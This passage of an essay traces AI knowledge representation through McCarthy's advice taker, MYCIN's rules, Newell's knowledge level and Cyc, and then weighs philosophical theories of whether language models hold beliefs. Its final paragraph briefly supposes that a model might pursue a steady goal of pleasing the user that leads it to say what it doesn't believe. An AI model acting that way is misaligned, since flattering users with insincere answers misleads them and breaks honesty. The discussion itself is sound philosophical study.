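It also has some general rules. If one thing is at a second and the second is at a third, the first is at the third. A person can walk between two places in a walkable area, and if he is at his car he can drive between two places in a drivable one. After going somewhere, he is there. From these rules and the goal, at(I, airport), the program deduces that the man can walk to the car, that he can then drive to the airport, and that doing both will achieve the goal. The deduction ends in a command, do(go(desk, car, walking)), which the program carries out.

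Someone who saw that command could conclude that the stored premises imply it, provided the deduction routine works. The command wouldn't show which premises were stored, because a program with the single instruction "to get to the airport, first walk to the car" would produce the same one. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to give the machine such specific sentences at the start. A hundred places in the county would need 4,950 sentences of the form "one can drive from here to there", one for each pair, and people clearly don't remember them all. To find out whether the program has the general rule, a questioner would have to try journeys the programmer is unlikely to have thought of.

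The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, called the paper half-baked. He said that if "at" means "near", the rule about "at" is false, since it would put everything near everything else. He also asked why one wouldn't just call a taxi. McCarthy answered that "at" meant only the relation between a place and a part of it, and that he had chosen the example to study a kind of reasoning, not to solve a practical problem. Those replies were fair, but McCarthy had only a sketch of an answer when Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few it needed. He agreed that the program's intelligence, if it had any, would lie in choosing premises and not in deducing things from them. So if the advice taker couldn't answer a question, it might lack the fact, or it might have the fact and never look it up.

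### Facts or procedures

McCarthy had contrasted telling a program facts with giving it instructions, and in the 1970s AI researchers argued about which was the better way to store knowledge. Terry Winograd's 1975 paper is a well-known account of the two sides. According to *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012), which draws on Winograd, declarativists thought that all human knowledge ultimately consists of stated facts, and proceduralists thought that it ultimately consists of procedures with no propositional content. This is close to the dispute between Ryle and the intellectualists, and *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy* (Rapaport, 2001) lists Ryle's essay on knowing how first. But the AI researchers also had to get programs to run, and each kind of storage had practical advantages for doing so.

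Procedures are faster. A program that contains the instructions "walk to the car, then drive to the airport" can start at once, while McCarthy's advice taker has to find its premises and derive seven intermediate statements before it acts. Procedures are also a natural way to store know-how about what to try first. Goldstein and Papert took the procedural side in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, arguing that intelligence depends on using large amounts of varied knowledge in procedural ways rather than on having a few general principles.

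Facts are more flexible than procedures because a program can use the same fact for many purposes. It can use the statement that the car is at home to plan a trip to the airport or to answer a question about where the car is. Facts are also easier to change. If the car goes to a garage, the user replaces one statement, and every later deduction takes account of the change. With procedures, a programmer has to find and rewrite each one that assumes the car is at home. McCarthy added that the meaning of a set of facts depends much less on order than that of a set of instructions, so it is easier to add an afterthought.

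The choice also affects what an observer can learn from the program's behaviour. A procedure that sends the man to his car works only if the car is at home, but that fact need not be written anywhere in the program. An observer could reasonably describe the program as "assuming" it, as with the chess program and its queen, whereas in the advice taker she could find the assumption written down.

### MYCIN's rules

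Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s. It was an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice by applying rules obtained from human experts. MYCIN advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and later on meningitis. It suggested which organism was causing an infection, often before the laboratory had identified it, and which drugs to give.

The builders had first tried a network of labelled links between concepts. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* explains why they gave it up. It was useless to ask the doctors on the project to tell them everything they knew, but when the doctors discussed particular difficult patients, small pieces of knowledge came out one at a time. Each could become an if-then rule that the doctors could read and criticize. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give several of these rules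 in English. Rule 037 comes to this:

- If the organism is gram-negative (it doesn't hold a certain laboratory stain), is rod-shaped, can grow with or without oxygen, and infected the patient outside hospital,
- then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which expresses how strongly the conclusion should be believed if the conditions definitely hold. If the conditions are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies this factor by their degree of certainty. With conditions certain only to degree 0.5, Rule 037 would contribute 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If another rule supported the same conclusion with 0.5, MYCIN would add half the difference between 0.4 and 1, giving 0.4 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7.

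MYCIN's certainty factors are not degrees of belief, although they look like them. A degree of belief of 0.8 in a claim leaves 0.2 for its denial, whereas a certainty factor of 0.8 leaves nothing, because 0 on this scale means no evidence either way and evidence against a claim gets a negative number. MYCIN's builders also wrote some rules to raise the importance of an organism such as *Pseudomonas* because failing to treat it would be dangerous. A high certainty factor could therefore reflect the danger of leaving an organism untreated as well as the strength of the evidence, so it would be a mistake to read it simply as MYCIN's confidence, even though the number was explicit.

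MYCIN used its rules by backward chaining, which means starting from a goal and working back to the facts needed to reach it. One consultation went roughly like this:

1. The goal is to identify the organism. MYCIN collects the rules that draw conclusions about identity and tries them in turn. Rule 009 fails.
2. Rule 003 could help, but one of its conditions mentions the organism's category. Finding the category becomes a new goal.
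3. Rule 037 draws a conclusion about category. The program has already established three of its conditions, but not whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.
4. No rule draws conclusions about that, so MYCIN puts the question to the doctor.

When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then printed that the answer would help determine the organism's category, listed the three conditions already established, and gave the rest of Rule 037 in English with its number. Typing WHY again moved up a step in the reasoning, to Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism. Typing HOW moved down, to the basis for something already established. For the finding that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, MYCIN cited Rule 027 and its certainty factor. For the stain, it cited the doctor's own answer to question 11.

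MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands began as a debugging aid. As *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts, Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's creators, added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, the programming language the group used. The group then realized that an English version would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added HOW.

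### Why MYCIN's explanations were good evidence

The printout of Rule 037 was far better evidence of a stored rule than the repairer's remark about checking the plug, which could equally have described a habit. The likelihood ratio is enormous because MYCIN would almost certainly print Rule 037 if it was using that rule, and would hardly ever print it otherwise unless there was a programming error. The same stored structure produced both the question to the doctor and the explanation of it. It therefore met both conditions of Smith's hypothesis, that people could read it as a statement and that it caused the behaviour.

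MYCIN's explanations could still misdescribe the program. Its rules were built from about 60 basic functions, each with a template for translating it into English, so a badly written template would have misdescribed every rule that used it. More importantly, MYCIN could read its rules but not the program that applied them. Scott and colleagues had written their own knowledge of that program into the routines that answered questions. If someone had changed how MYCIN applied its rules without updating those routines, it would have kept giving the old explanation, which would have been just as fluent but wrong.

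MYCIN's builders found the last step of a consultation, choosing a treatment, hard to express as rules, so they first wrote it as ordinary LISP code. The code worked, but it gave the WHY command no rule to print, so MYCIN couldn't justify its choice of drugs the way it justified its diagnoses. William Clancey, then a doctoral student on the project, later rewrote this part, but he couldn't put all of it into rules either. His version used a procedure to propose treatments and rules to evaluate them, and he designed the procedure so that the program could explain its steps.

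A programmer could have attached a prewritten explanation to the original code, but it would have been accurate only if someone kept it consistent with the code. A doctor reading the explanation would have had no way to tell whether anyone had.

### The meningitis evaluation

An accurate report of Rule 037 doesn't show that the rule is good medicine. For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues had a doctor who didn't know the program's methods choose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. They used written summaries of the cases to run MYCIN, and gave the same summaries to five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions.

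Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions. They didn't know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist would have given the same treatment or thought it a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases accepted by most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
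|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. MYCIN led the best of them by only two ratings out of eighty, and there were only ten cases, so its exact rank doesn't mean much. We can reasonably conclude that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists did on cases like these. The 35 per cent of ratings that marked MYCIN's prescriptions unacceptable didn't necessarily mean the prescriptions were wrong. In one case MYCIN and four of the evaluators chose penicillin, but the other four evaluators marked it unacceptable because they would have added a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism.

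If knowledge is the ability to produce correct answers, the evaluators' ratings are good evidence that MYCIN knew a lot about treating meningitis. They aren't evidence that it stored this knowledge as rules, because the evaluators saw only prescriptions and would have given the same ratings to a program with the same medicine written directly into its LISP code. The WHY command did display the rules, but it would have displayed a medically disastrous rule just as accurately as a good one, so its output isn't evidence that the rules were correct.

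### What the rules left out

Clancey found a gap that neither kind of evidence had exposed when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, through a program called GUIDON. He expected this to be straightforward because the rules came from experts and MYCIN could already generate explanations. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) reports his surprise at how little those explanations helped students.

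MYCIN had a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. The drug binds to growing bone and can permanently blacken the teeth, but none of that was in the program. When a user asked WHY, MYCIN could only justify its current question by displaying the rule that needed the answer and the goal that the rule served. Its explanations didn't include why the rule was correct. A doctor who knows about the teeth can decide to break the rule when a child's life is at stake, but MYCIN couldn't make that judgment because it had only the rule and not the reasons behind it.

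The rules also left out strategy. MYCIN determined whether the infection was meningitis before it asked whether it was bacterial, because the rule listed the conditions in that order. The person who wrote the rule had a reason for the order, but the program did not contain that reason. In other cases there was no reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so the only explanation for its asking about alcohol before steroids could be that one rule had a lower number than another.

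The order of a rule's conditions could encode a fact that no rule stated. Some rules checked that the patient was over 17 before checking whether he was an alcoholic, so MYCIN never asked about a small child's drinking. It behaved as if it knew that children are rarely alcoholics. Its knowledge base also never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium, although MYCIN reasoned about *E. coli*. So even a system designed to hold its knowledge in readable rules kept part of it in procedural form, which the WHY command couldn't show.

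When Clancey asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. It would therefore be unfair to deny that MYCIN knew the tetracycline rule just because it lacked the chemistry. Adding more rules would never complete the justification, because each step can have a justification of its own. Clancey points out that for tetracycline these soon involve the theory of chemical bonds. He thought that an explanation satisfies people once it connects with something they already understand, such as the idea that nobody wants black teeth. A program could print that idea as a sentence, but MYCIN had nothing equivalent to already understanding it.

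Clancey's later view was harsher. As a student, he had labelled his printed listing of Mycin's rules "What Mycin Knows". In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) says a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." He adds that having a representation in your pocket doesn't make you intelligent.

MYCIN used its rules, unlike the robot with the unread encyclopedia, so the comparison with a pocket isn't quite right. But Clancey's correction of the label is sound, because the listing is primarily evidence about the doctors who supplied the rules and numbers. Whether it also lists what MYCIN knew depends on what knowledge requires. MYCIN knew the tetracycline rule if using a true rule correctly is enough, but if knowledge requires some understanding of what the rule is about and when to set it aside, MYCIN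 didn't know it, however good its prescriptions were.

### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, thought that both sides of such arguments were looking for knowledge at the wrong level of description. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) was his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published as a journal article in 1982. Engineers already described computers at several levels. They could describe the same machine as electrical circuits or as a program that manipulates symbols, and neither description was more correct. Newell proposed a further level above the symbols, which describes a system only by its goals and what it knows.

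At the knowledge level, a single law, which Newell called the principle of rationality, predicts behaviour: agents do whatever they know will achieve their goals. Observers can also use the law in reverse, to infer what an agent knows from its goals and behaviour. If a program's goal is to cure the patient, and it prescribes penicillin for one organism and a different drug for another and is right each time, then it knows which drug works on which organism. *The Knowledge Level* does not specify how the system represents this knowledge. Murdock (1997) summarises Newell as separating knowledge, the content of information, from representation, the form of that information and the means of accessing it.

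On this account, MYCIN's drug-selection code contained as much knowledge when it was plain LISP as it did after Clancey rewrote it, provided that it chose the same drugs. The rewrite changed only how the knowledge was represented, so the procedural-declarative controversy is a dispute about engineering. It also follows that the WHY command showed how MYCIN stored its knowledge, although it had seemed to show what MYCIN knew.

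Newell's proposal makes outward behaviour much better evidence of knowledge, but only for someone who already knows the goals behind it. For example, a poisoner who wrongly thought penicillin was deadly would prescribe it to the same patients as a doctor who knew it would cure them. This isn't a problem for MYCIN, because its builders chose its goals, but it will be for some other systems.

The other problem is that knowledge at this level includes whatever a system could infer from its information. Someone who knows the rules of chess has all the information needed to work out the best move in any position. By the principle of rationality she should play perfectly, but she doesn't. To predict her moves, we have to know how she stores and searches for information, which the knowledge level leaves out. Bar-Hillel's question to McCarthy about how the machine will find the relevant facts still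 has to be answered at a lower level.

### Cyc

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned for. They lacked knowledge that almost everyone has. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, became known in the 1970s for programs that made mathematical discoveries. He recalls in WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994) that around 1983 he noticed almost every branch of AI was held back by its programs' lack of common sense.

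Lenat's remedy was to write the missing knowledge down. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a knowledge base by hand. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives some samples:

- Nobody eats while asleep.
- Other people's noses are usually visible, and their hearts usually aren't.
- You can't remember events that haven't happened yet.
- Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

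Encyclopedias leave out commonsense facts because every reader knows them. Lenat argued that a machine couldn't learn these facts by reading, because it would need them in order to read. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. He claimed that word statistics couldn't determine what "they" refers to in such cases, while a few facts about police and demonstrators made it trivial.

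Cyc drew conclusions differently from both McCarthy's advice taker and MYCIN. Its assertions were true only by default and within a context. For example, people usually can't see each other's hearts, but a surgeon can during heart surgery. To answer a question, Cyc gathered the arguments for and against a conclusion and compared them. Lenat mostly avoided certainty factors because he had seen builders of expert systems adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place just to make one rule override another. Numbers chosen for that reason don't measure anyone's confidence. Cyc could instead store the statement that one assertion was less likely than another.

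General assertions also saved work. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, and its developers entered one rule that two occupations are usually independent unless one is a kind of the other, along with about a thousand assertions like "surgeons are doctors". These replaced nearly a million rules such as "doctors are rarely plumbers". The number of stored assertions is therefore a poor measure of how much Cyc could answer, as Lenat insisted.

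Like MYCIN, Cyc could show its reasoning. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors would type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart). The system was meant to return the patients and the chain of logic used to select them.

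A correct answer was much weaker evidence of what else Cyc knew. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist who questioned Cyc in 1994, told Stanford Magazine that it knew that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not that you die without food. According to a forum post about the same session, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, it knew that bread was food but not that bread wasn't a drink. Anyone who knows the size of a serving of soup also knows that people need to eat, because nobody could grow up learning the first fact without the second. But employees typed in Cyc's assertions, and they could enter the first without entering the second. How far one right answer is evidence of related knowledge therefore depends on how the system acquired its knowledge.

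Cyc's wrong answers were also ambiguous. Pratt's results may reflect missing facts, or facts that the program failed to combine. Lenat reports that his team gave up completeness of inference in return for efficiency and a more expressive language, so Cyc could hold premises that implied an answer and still fail to derive it. On Newell's account, Cyc would have known any answer its premises implied, which seems too generous to a system that couldn't produce the answer when asked.

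### Was Cyc a failure?

*Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) concludes that the Cyc project failed. By then, Cyc had grown to about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Lenat had predicted that once people had entered enough by hand, Cyc would begin to learn for itself by reading and running its own experiments. He repeatedly said that this breakthrough was near, but it never came. The summary of the essay in Liu's *Cyc* adds that Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, was secretive and insular, and that there is still no evidence that the system has general intelligence.

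In 1995, Lenat defended Cyc by arguing that nobody knew how far a user would get with something simpler that lacked common sense, and that experience would settle the question. He guessed that most applications would end up combining several sources, including Cyc and neural networks. He also said that he and his first collaborator had begun despite having little chance of success because they saw no alternative.

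Language models trained on ordinary text now routinely handle sentences like the one about the police and the demonstrators, although nobody entered facts about either. This counts heavily against Lenat's claim that a machine had to be given common sense by hand before it could learn from reading. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) say more cautiously that researchers haven't conclusively settled Lenat's question. But they credit neural networks working with other tools with much of the progress on the tasks he had in mind, such as translation and understanding speech.

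Liu judges Cyc against what it was supposed to become, which leaves open whether an explicit store of facts is useful. Chaudhri and colleagues, a group of more than thirty researchers, want to build a new one. They propose a shared public knowledge resource that people can inspect and verify, made of modules that engineers could install as easily as a software library. Each piece would come with a record of its source and the contexts where it applies. They also think the builders should stop arguing over the ideal form of representation and focus on making different forms work together. Language models might help write the content, so experts would no longer have to write all of it.

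They argue for such a resource mainly because its users could check what it contains. They write that language models perform very well on tasks that need knowledge of the world, but that this knowledge is mostly implicit and it has been hard to guarantee how or when a model will use it. If a fact-checking system built on the new resource rejected a claim, a user could find the statement responsible, see who had supplied it and correct it if it was wrong. Researchers have tried querying language models as though they were knowledge bases, but a model's answer doesn't come with a rule, such as Rule 037, that anyone can look up.

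## What it would take for a language model to have beliefs

A language model has no list of rules that we can read to find out what it believes, as the expert system MYCIN did, so whether it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia depends much more on what belief is. Representationalists think that a belief is a representation inside the believer that causes what it says and does. For them, a model's answer is at most an effect of its belief. Dispositionalists think that to believe something is to have certain tendencies, so tending to answer "Canberra" is part of having the belief. Interpretationists think that a system believes whatever best predicts its actions on the assumption that it is rational, so the model's answers are data that any account of its beliefs has to fit.

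### McCarthy's thermostat

In 1979, John McCarthy argued that even a thermostat has beliefs. He said it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and that it turns on the heating when it believes the room is too cold. He wanted a theory for complicated machines, and thermostats were its simplest case. He didn't think anyone needed to talk about beliefs to understand a thermostat. He compared doing so to counting zero and one as numbers, which nobody would bother to do if no collection had more than one member. Most people find the idea of a thermostat with beliefs absurd, so a good test of a theory of belief is whether it can explain why.

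Representationalists hold that to believe *p* is to have an inner state that represents *p* and has the right causal powers. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Fodor's version, in which such states can be true or false, cause things, and mostly fit the rough generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch. The bend carries information about the temperature, causes the heating to come on, and can be wrong if someone holds an ice cube against the strip. But the thermostat can't combine "it is too cold" with anything else to conclude, say, that someone has left a window open. A representationalist therefore has a reason, based on the thermostat's mechanism, to deny that it has beliefs. The heating coming on would not reveal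 this limitation, because a machine with a much richer inner life might do the same.

Dispositionalists have more trouble excluding the thermostat. On Robert Stalnaker's definition, something believes *p* if it tends to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if *p* and its other beliefs were true. The thermostat seems to believe that the room is too cold, because it turns on the heating, which would tend to bring the room to the temperature on the dial if the room were too cold. A dispositionalist can exclude it by requiring a richer set of tendencies. A person who believes that the room is too cold will also put on a jumper, complain, look for an open window and expect her guests to shiver, while the thermostat only turns on the heating.

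Interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed, assigns beliefs and desires together, much as Newell's knowledge level assigns knowledge in light of goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that a simple version might credit thermometers with beliefs, but that Dennett's doesn't, because it requires belief attributions to predict behavior better than other descriptions do. A thermostat doesn't meet this requirement, because "It turns the heating on below 19 degrees" already predicts everything it does.

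The theories also treat a stray answer differently. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia fifty times and answers "Canberra" forty-nine times and "Sydney" once. A representationalist will want to know whether the same inner state was present when the model answered "Sydney" and something interfered with it. A dispositionalist can say that the model's tendency to answer "Canberra" is very strong but imperfect, as with most human beliefs. For an interpretationist, the best overall account of the model probably still includes the belief that Canberra is the capital and treats "Sydney" as a slip. All three could agree that the model has this belief, but only the representationalist could still reasonably doubt it after learning every answer the model would ever give to any question.

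### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defends a demanding kind of dispositionalism. His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted when she sees them and think less of the taste of a friend who wears them. These tendencies hold only other things being equal, since she may keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings. Some are dispositions to behave, some are cognitive, such as dispositions to draw conclusions, and some are phenomenal, meaning dispositions to have conscious experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a dispositionalist theory *wide* if it includes phenomenal dispositions, as Schwitzgebel's does, and *narrow* if it doesn't.

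On either version, it doesn't matter what produces the dispositions. Schwitzgebel says that if outward behaviour were all that counted, even a solid lump of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous, provided it always acted and reacted exactly as such a believer does, though he grants that no such wood is physically possible. He defends ignoring the mechanism on the grounds that we care what people believe because we want to know how they will act, feel and reason. Suppose we found that half of our friends had quite different inner workings but the same dispositions, and we kept the word "belief" for the other half. We would soon need a word for what both halves share, and that word would be more useful. This seems right for everyday purposes, but it is less convincing when someone wants to know whether the dispositions will last in unfamiliar circumstances, because a system's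 mechanism is often the best guide to that.

Since nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious, Schwitzgebel proposes the term *belief\** for a state that has the behavioural side of belief, and the cognitive side so far as it can be defined through behaviour, with no commitment about experience. A language model has the belief\* that *p*, roughly, if:

- it consistently outputs *p*, or something to the same effect, when someone asks directly;
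- it often outputs *p* when *p* is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies *p*, claims not to know it, or denies what obviously follows from it;
- when *p* and its other beliefs\* obviously imply *q*, and *q* matters to what it is writing, it commonly outputs *q* or enters a state that makes *q* likelier later;
- all of this is fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against *p*.

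In 2023, Schwitzgebel asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The answer is cobalt. GPT-4 said iron, then changed to technetium without explaining why. In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also began with iron, which it said was element 27. It then listed iron as element 26 and cobalt as element 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. On this question, both models fail several of the conditions for belief. GPT-4 did much better on the capital of France. It contradicted Schwitzgebel when he suggested that the capital was Nice, and it recommended places other than Paris to a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital.

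A dispositionalist can conclude that GPT-4 had a belief\* about Paris and none about what is two places to the right of manganese, and that there is nothing further to discover. For a representationalist, the evidence is less clear. Claude's list gave every atomic number correctly, so it may have represented all the facts it needed and failed to put them together, as Cyc often did. Equally, the good answers about Paris make an inner representation likely but don't prove there is one. An interpretationist can't find a rational belief about element 27 that fits a reply in which it is first iron and then cobalt, though crediting Claude with the atomic numbers in its list might still predict many of its other answers. (Later models are much steadier on facts like these, so the examples show how to apply the theories, not what models can do now.)

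Schwitzgebel thinks that conscious experience is part of the full profile of belief, so something with all the right behaviour and no experience would be at best an in-between case, neither clearly a believer nor clearly not one. His reason is that we care about people's inner lives as well as their actions. If someone sincerely said that *p* while inwardly thinking the opposite, we wouldn't know what to call her state. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that few theories of belief require experience. They argue that if advanced aliens landed, we could know that they had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious. They also point out that Schwitzgebel hasn't shown that including experience explains anything that behavioural and cognitive dispositions don't.

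The reply about aliens is strong, but people might describe the aliens as believers only because they assume that such creatures are conscious. Schwitzgebel expects that people will drop the asterisk because it is awkward to pronounce, and that "belief" will slowly change its meaning to cover machines. The distinction matters when interpreting a model's outputs because careful questioning can establish that the model has a belief\* but not that it has experiences. The model learned to write from the texts of people who had experiences, so it would probably describe them whether or not it had them.

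### Shanahan's objection to the bare model

A critic can accept that GPT-4 gave steady answers about Paris and still deny that the network behind them believed anything. The best-known argument for this view is in Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He distinguishes the bare model, meaning the network's architecture and trained parameters, from the larger system that a user talks to. A bare model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". Shanahan says that in both cases we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text, and that the difference between a fact about the world and a line from a nursery rhyme matters only to us.

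He argues that even if the model knows which words follow which, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Otherwise, knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would be the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which isn't a claim. An encyclopedia also contains the fact about Burundi, but nobody thinks the encyclopedia believes it.

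The nursery rhyme shows only that predicting words is not always a matter of knowing facts. It leaves open that a model might predict some words by means of facts. Shanahan's main argument is meant to exclude this:

1. Nothing has beliefs about our world unless it can tell truth from falsehood, which includes changing its beliefs appropriately when evidence from that world goes against them.
2. A bare model has no access to anything outside its text against which it could measure its words, and no other way to apply a standard of truth.
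3. So a bare model has no beliefs, whatever mechanisms it has developed inside.

Shanahan thinks that a simple question-answering system built around the model also lacks beliefs, though it at least makes sense to ask whether it has them. He doesn't rely on any particular theory of belief, and he allows that some future system based on a language model could have beliefs. He also doesn't object to people casually saying that a chatbot "knows" where Burundi is, just as they say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park.

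Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, answer several objections to the idea that a language model can represent the world. They argue that a model's inner states are causally connected to things like cats, because cats cause people to write about cats and this text shapes the model. The connection is indirect, but a representation needn't be in direct contact with what it represents. A barometer reading represents a coming storm although the storm doesn't cause it, because a fall in air pressure causes both. They add that a capable enough reader of text could form hypotheses about what produced the text, as scientists do about things too small to see. Representing the world may also be a good way to predict words, even if training rewards only prediction. For example, researchers trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. From its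 activations they could tell which squares were black, white or empty, and when they altered those activations, the network's next moves changed to match.

The Othello result counts against Shanahan's claim that a model's inner mechanisms can't be sensitive to anything but words, but it doesn't fully answer him. In Othello, the moves completely determine the board, so the list of moves gives a network all the information about the game. Texts about Rwanda can be wrong, so they don't determine where Burundi is. The long causal chain doesn't fully answer him either. It explains how an inner state could be *about* cats, but Shanahan's first premise concerns whether the model could ever get evidence from cats that it was mistaken.

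Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Grace Helton's argument that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong evidence against it. Models do adapt to what they read within a conversation, even though users can't change their trained weights by talking to them. If a user pastes in a notice that a road is closed, the model will plan a different route. Shanahan could object that the notice is just more text, which the model can't check. But most people's beliefs about Burundi also come entirely from text and other people. Unlike the model, people can go and look, or find out in some other way, and Shanahan has to hold that this ability matters even for beliefs they never check.

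In a 2025 book defending AI minds, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever refuse to start from how a model works. Like Millière and Buckner, they think it is a fallacy to argue that something can't be a believer because it is "just" a next-word predictor. They start instead from plain descriptions of what ChatGPT does, namely that it answers questions and makes suggestions. Answering a question correctly normally involves knowing the answer, and knowing something normally involves believing it. By steps like these, they conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions. When critics list things that a model lacks, such as a body or contact with the world, Cappelen and Dever reply either that the model does have the thing or that a thinker doesn't need it. They often point to people who lack the same thing and plainly have minds.

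Cappelen and Dever are right that the word "just" adds nothing to the argument, and the comparison with people is a useful check on any proposed requirement. Their positive argument is weaker. The generalisation that people who answer correctly usually know the answer comes from experience of people, whom we already take to have beliefs. A recorded train timetable line also "answers" callers, and nobody infers that the recording has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever would rightly say that ChatGPT answers in a much fuller sense. But explaining that difference requires mentioning things like its flexibility and its use of one fact to work out another, which brings back the questions about theories of belief that they hoped to avoid.

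### Tools and bodies

Shanahan's argument allows that a system containing a language model might have beliefs if it can also detect its own errors. He finds talk of belief more compelling for a system that regularly consults Wikipedia and uses it to correct the model's predictions, though he warns that such a system is still very unlike a person. Most models that took in pictures in 2022 had only indirect contact with the world, because they had learned only which words tend to go with which images. One of them might output "dog" because the picture contained a kennel. Shanahan thinks talk of belief would be less of a problem for a system that formed hypotheses about an image, checked them and retrained itself not to repeat the false ones.

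Shanahan's example of a system with a body is SayCan, a robot that carried out household requests. If someone had spilled a drink, the language model scored how useful possible actions, such as finding a sponge, would be. A separate module used the robot's sensors to score how feasible each action was at that moment, and the robot chose the action with the best combined score. Although the robot's choices therefore depended partly on its surroundings, Shanahan was still reluctant to say that it understood the situation, because it used language for very little and its model had learned language from text alone, without sharing a world with other speakers.

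The published version of Goldstein and Levinstein's paper discusses coding agents, which are language models with access to files, editors and other tools. These agents can run the code they write, read the error messages and try something else. Suppose an agent claims that its function returns a list in alphabetical order, a test shows that it doesn't, and the agent withdraws the claim and fixes the function. The test result depends on what the program does, not on which words are likely to follow the claim. This looks like what Shanahan asked for, the ability to revise a claim using evidence from outside the text. The result does reach the model as text, but evidence reaches people's brains as nerve impulses, and in both cases what matters is what caused the signal.

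Schwitzgebel makes the same point with an imagined nursing robot. The robot stores a client's pills in the second drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. When the pills are due, it goes to that drawer, finds it empty, asks whether anyone has moved the pills and starts to search. This is very hard to describe without saying that the robot believed the pills were in the drawer and then found out they weren't.

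On Shanahan's own terms, tools and bodies can remove his main objection, at least on subjects where the system can check itself. His remaining doubts are about how much such systems differ from us, since they share no evolutionary past with us and didn't learn to speak by doing things with other speakers. These differences are good reasons to be cautious about predicting a system's behavior from what we know of people, but he gives much less reason to think that a system must be like us in these ways to have beliefs. His argument also implies that the believer, if there is one, is the whole system, including its tools, so a network could stop being part of a believer if it lost its way to run tests.

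### Which thing would hold the belief?

Goldstein and Levinstein think that the most serious threat to crediting models with beliefs is instability, because a small change in the wording of a request can produce very different behaviour. They suggest that the instability may be superficial, and that the model may have a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, which sometimes leads it to say what it doesn't believe. Or each session may be a separate agent. A session that plays chess would then have the goal of winning, and no goals concerning a poem that the same model is writing in another session. If so, conflicting answers from different sessions don't show that any one agent contradicts itself.

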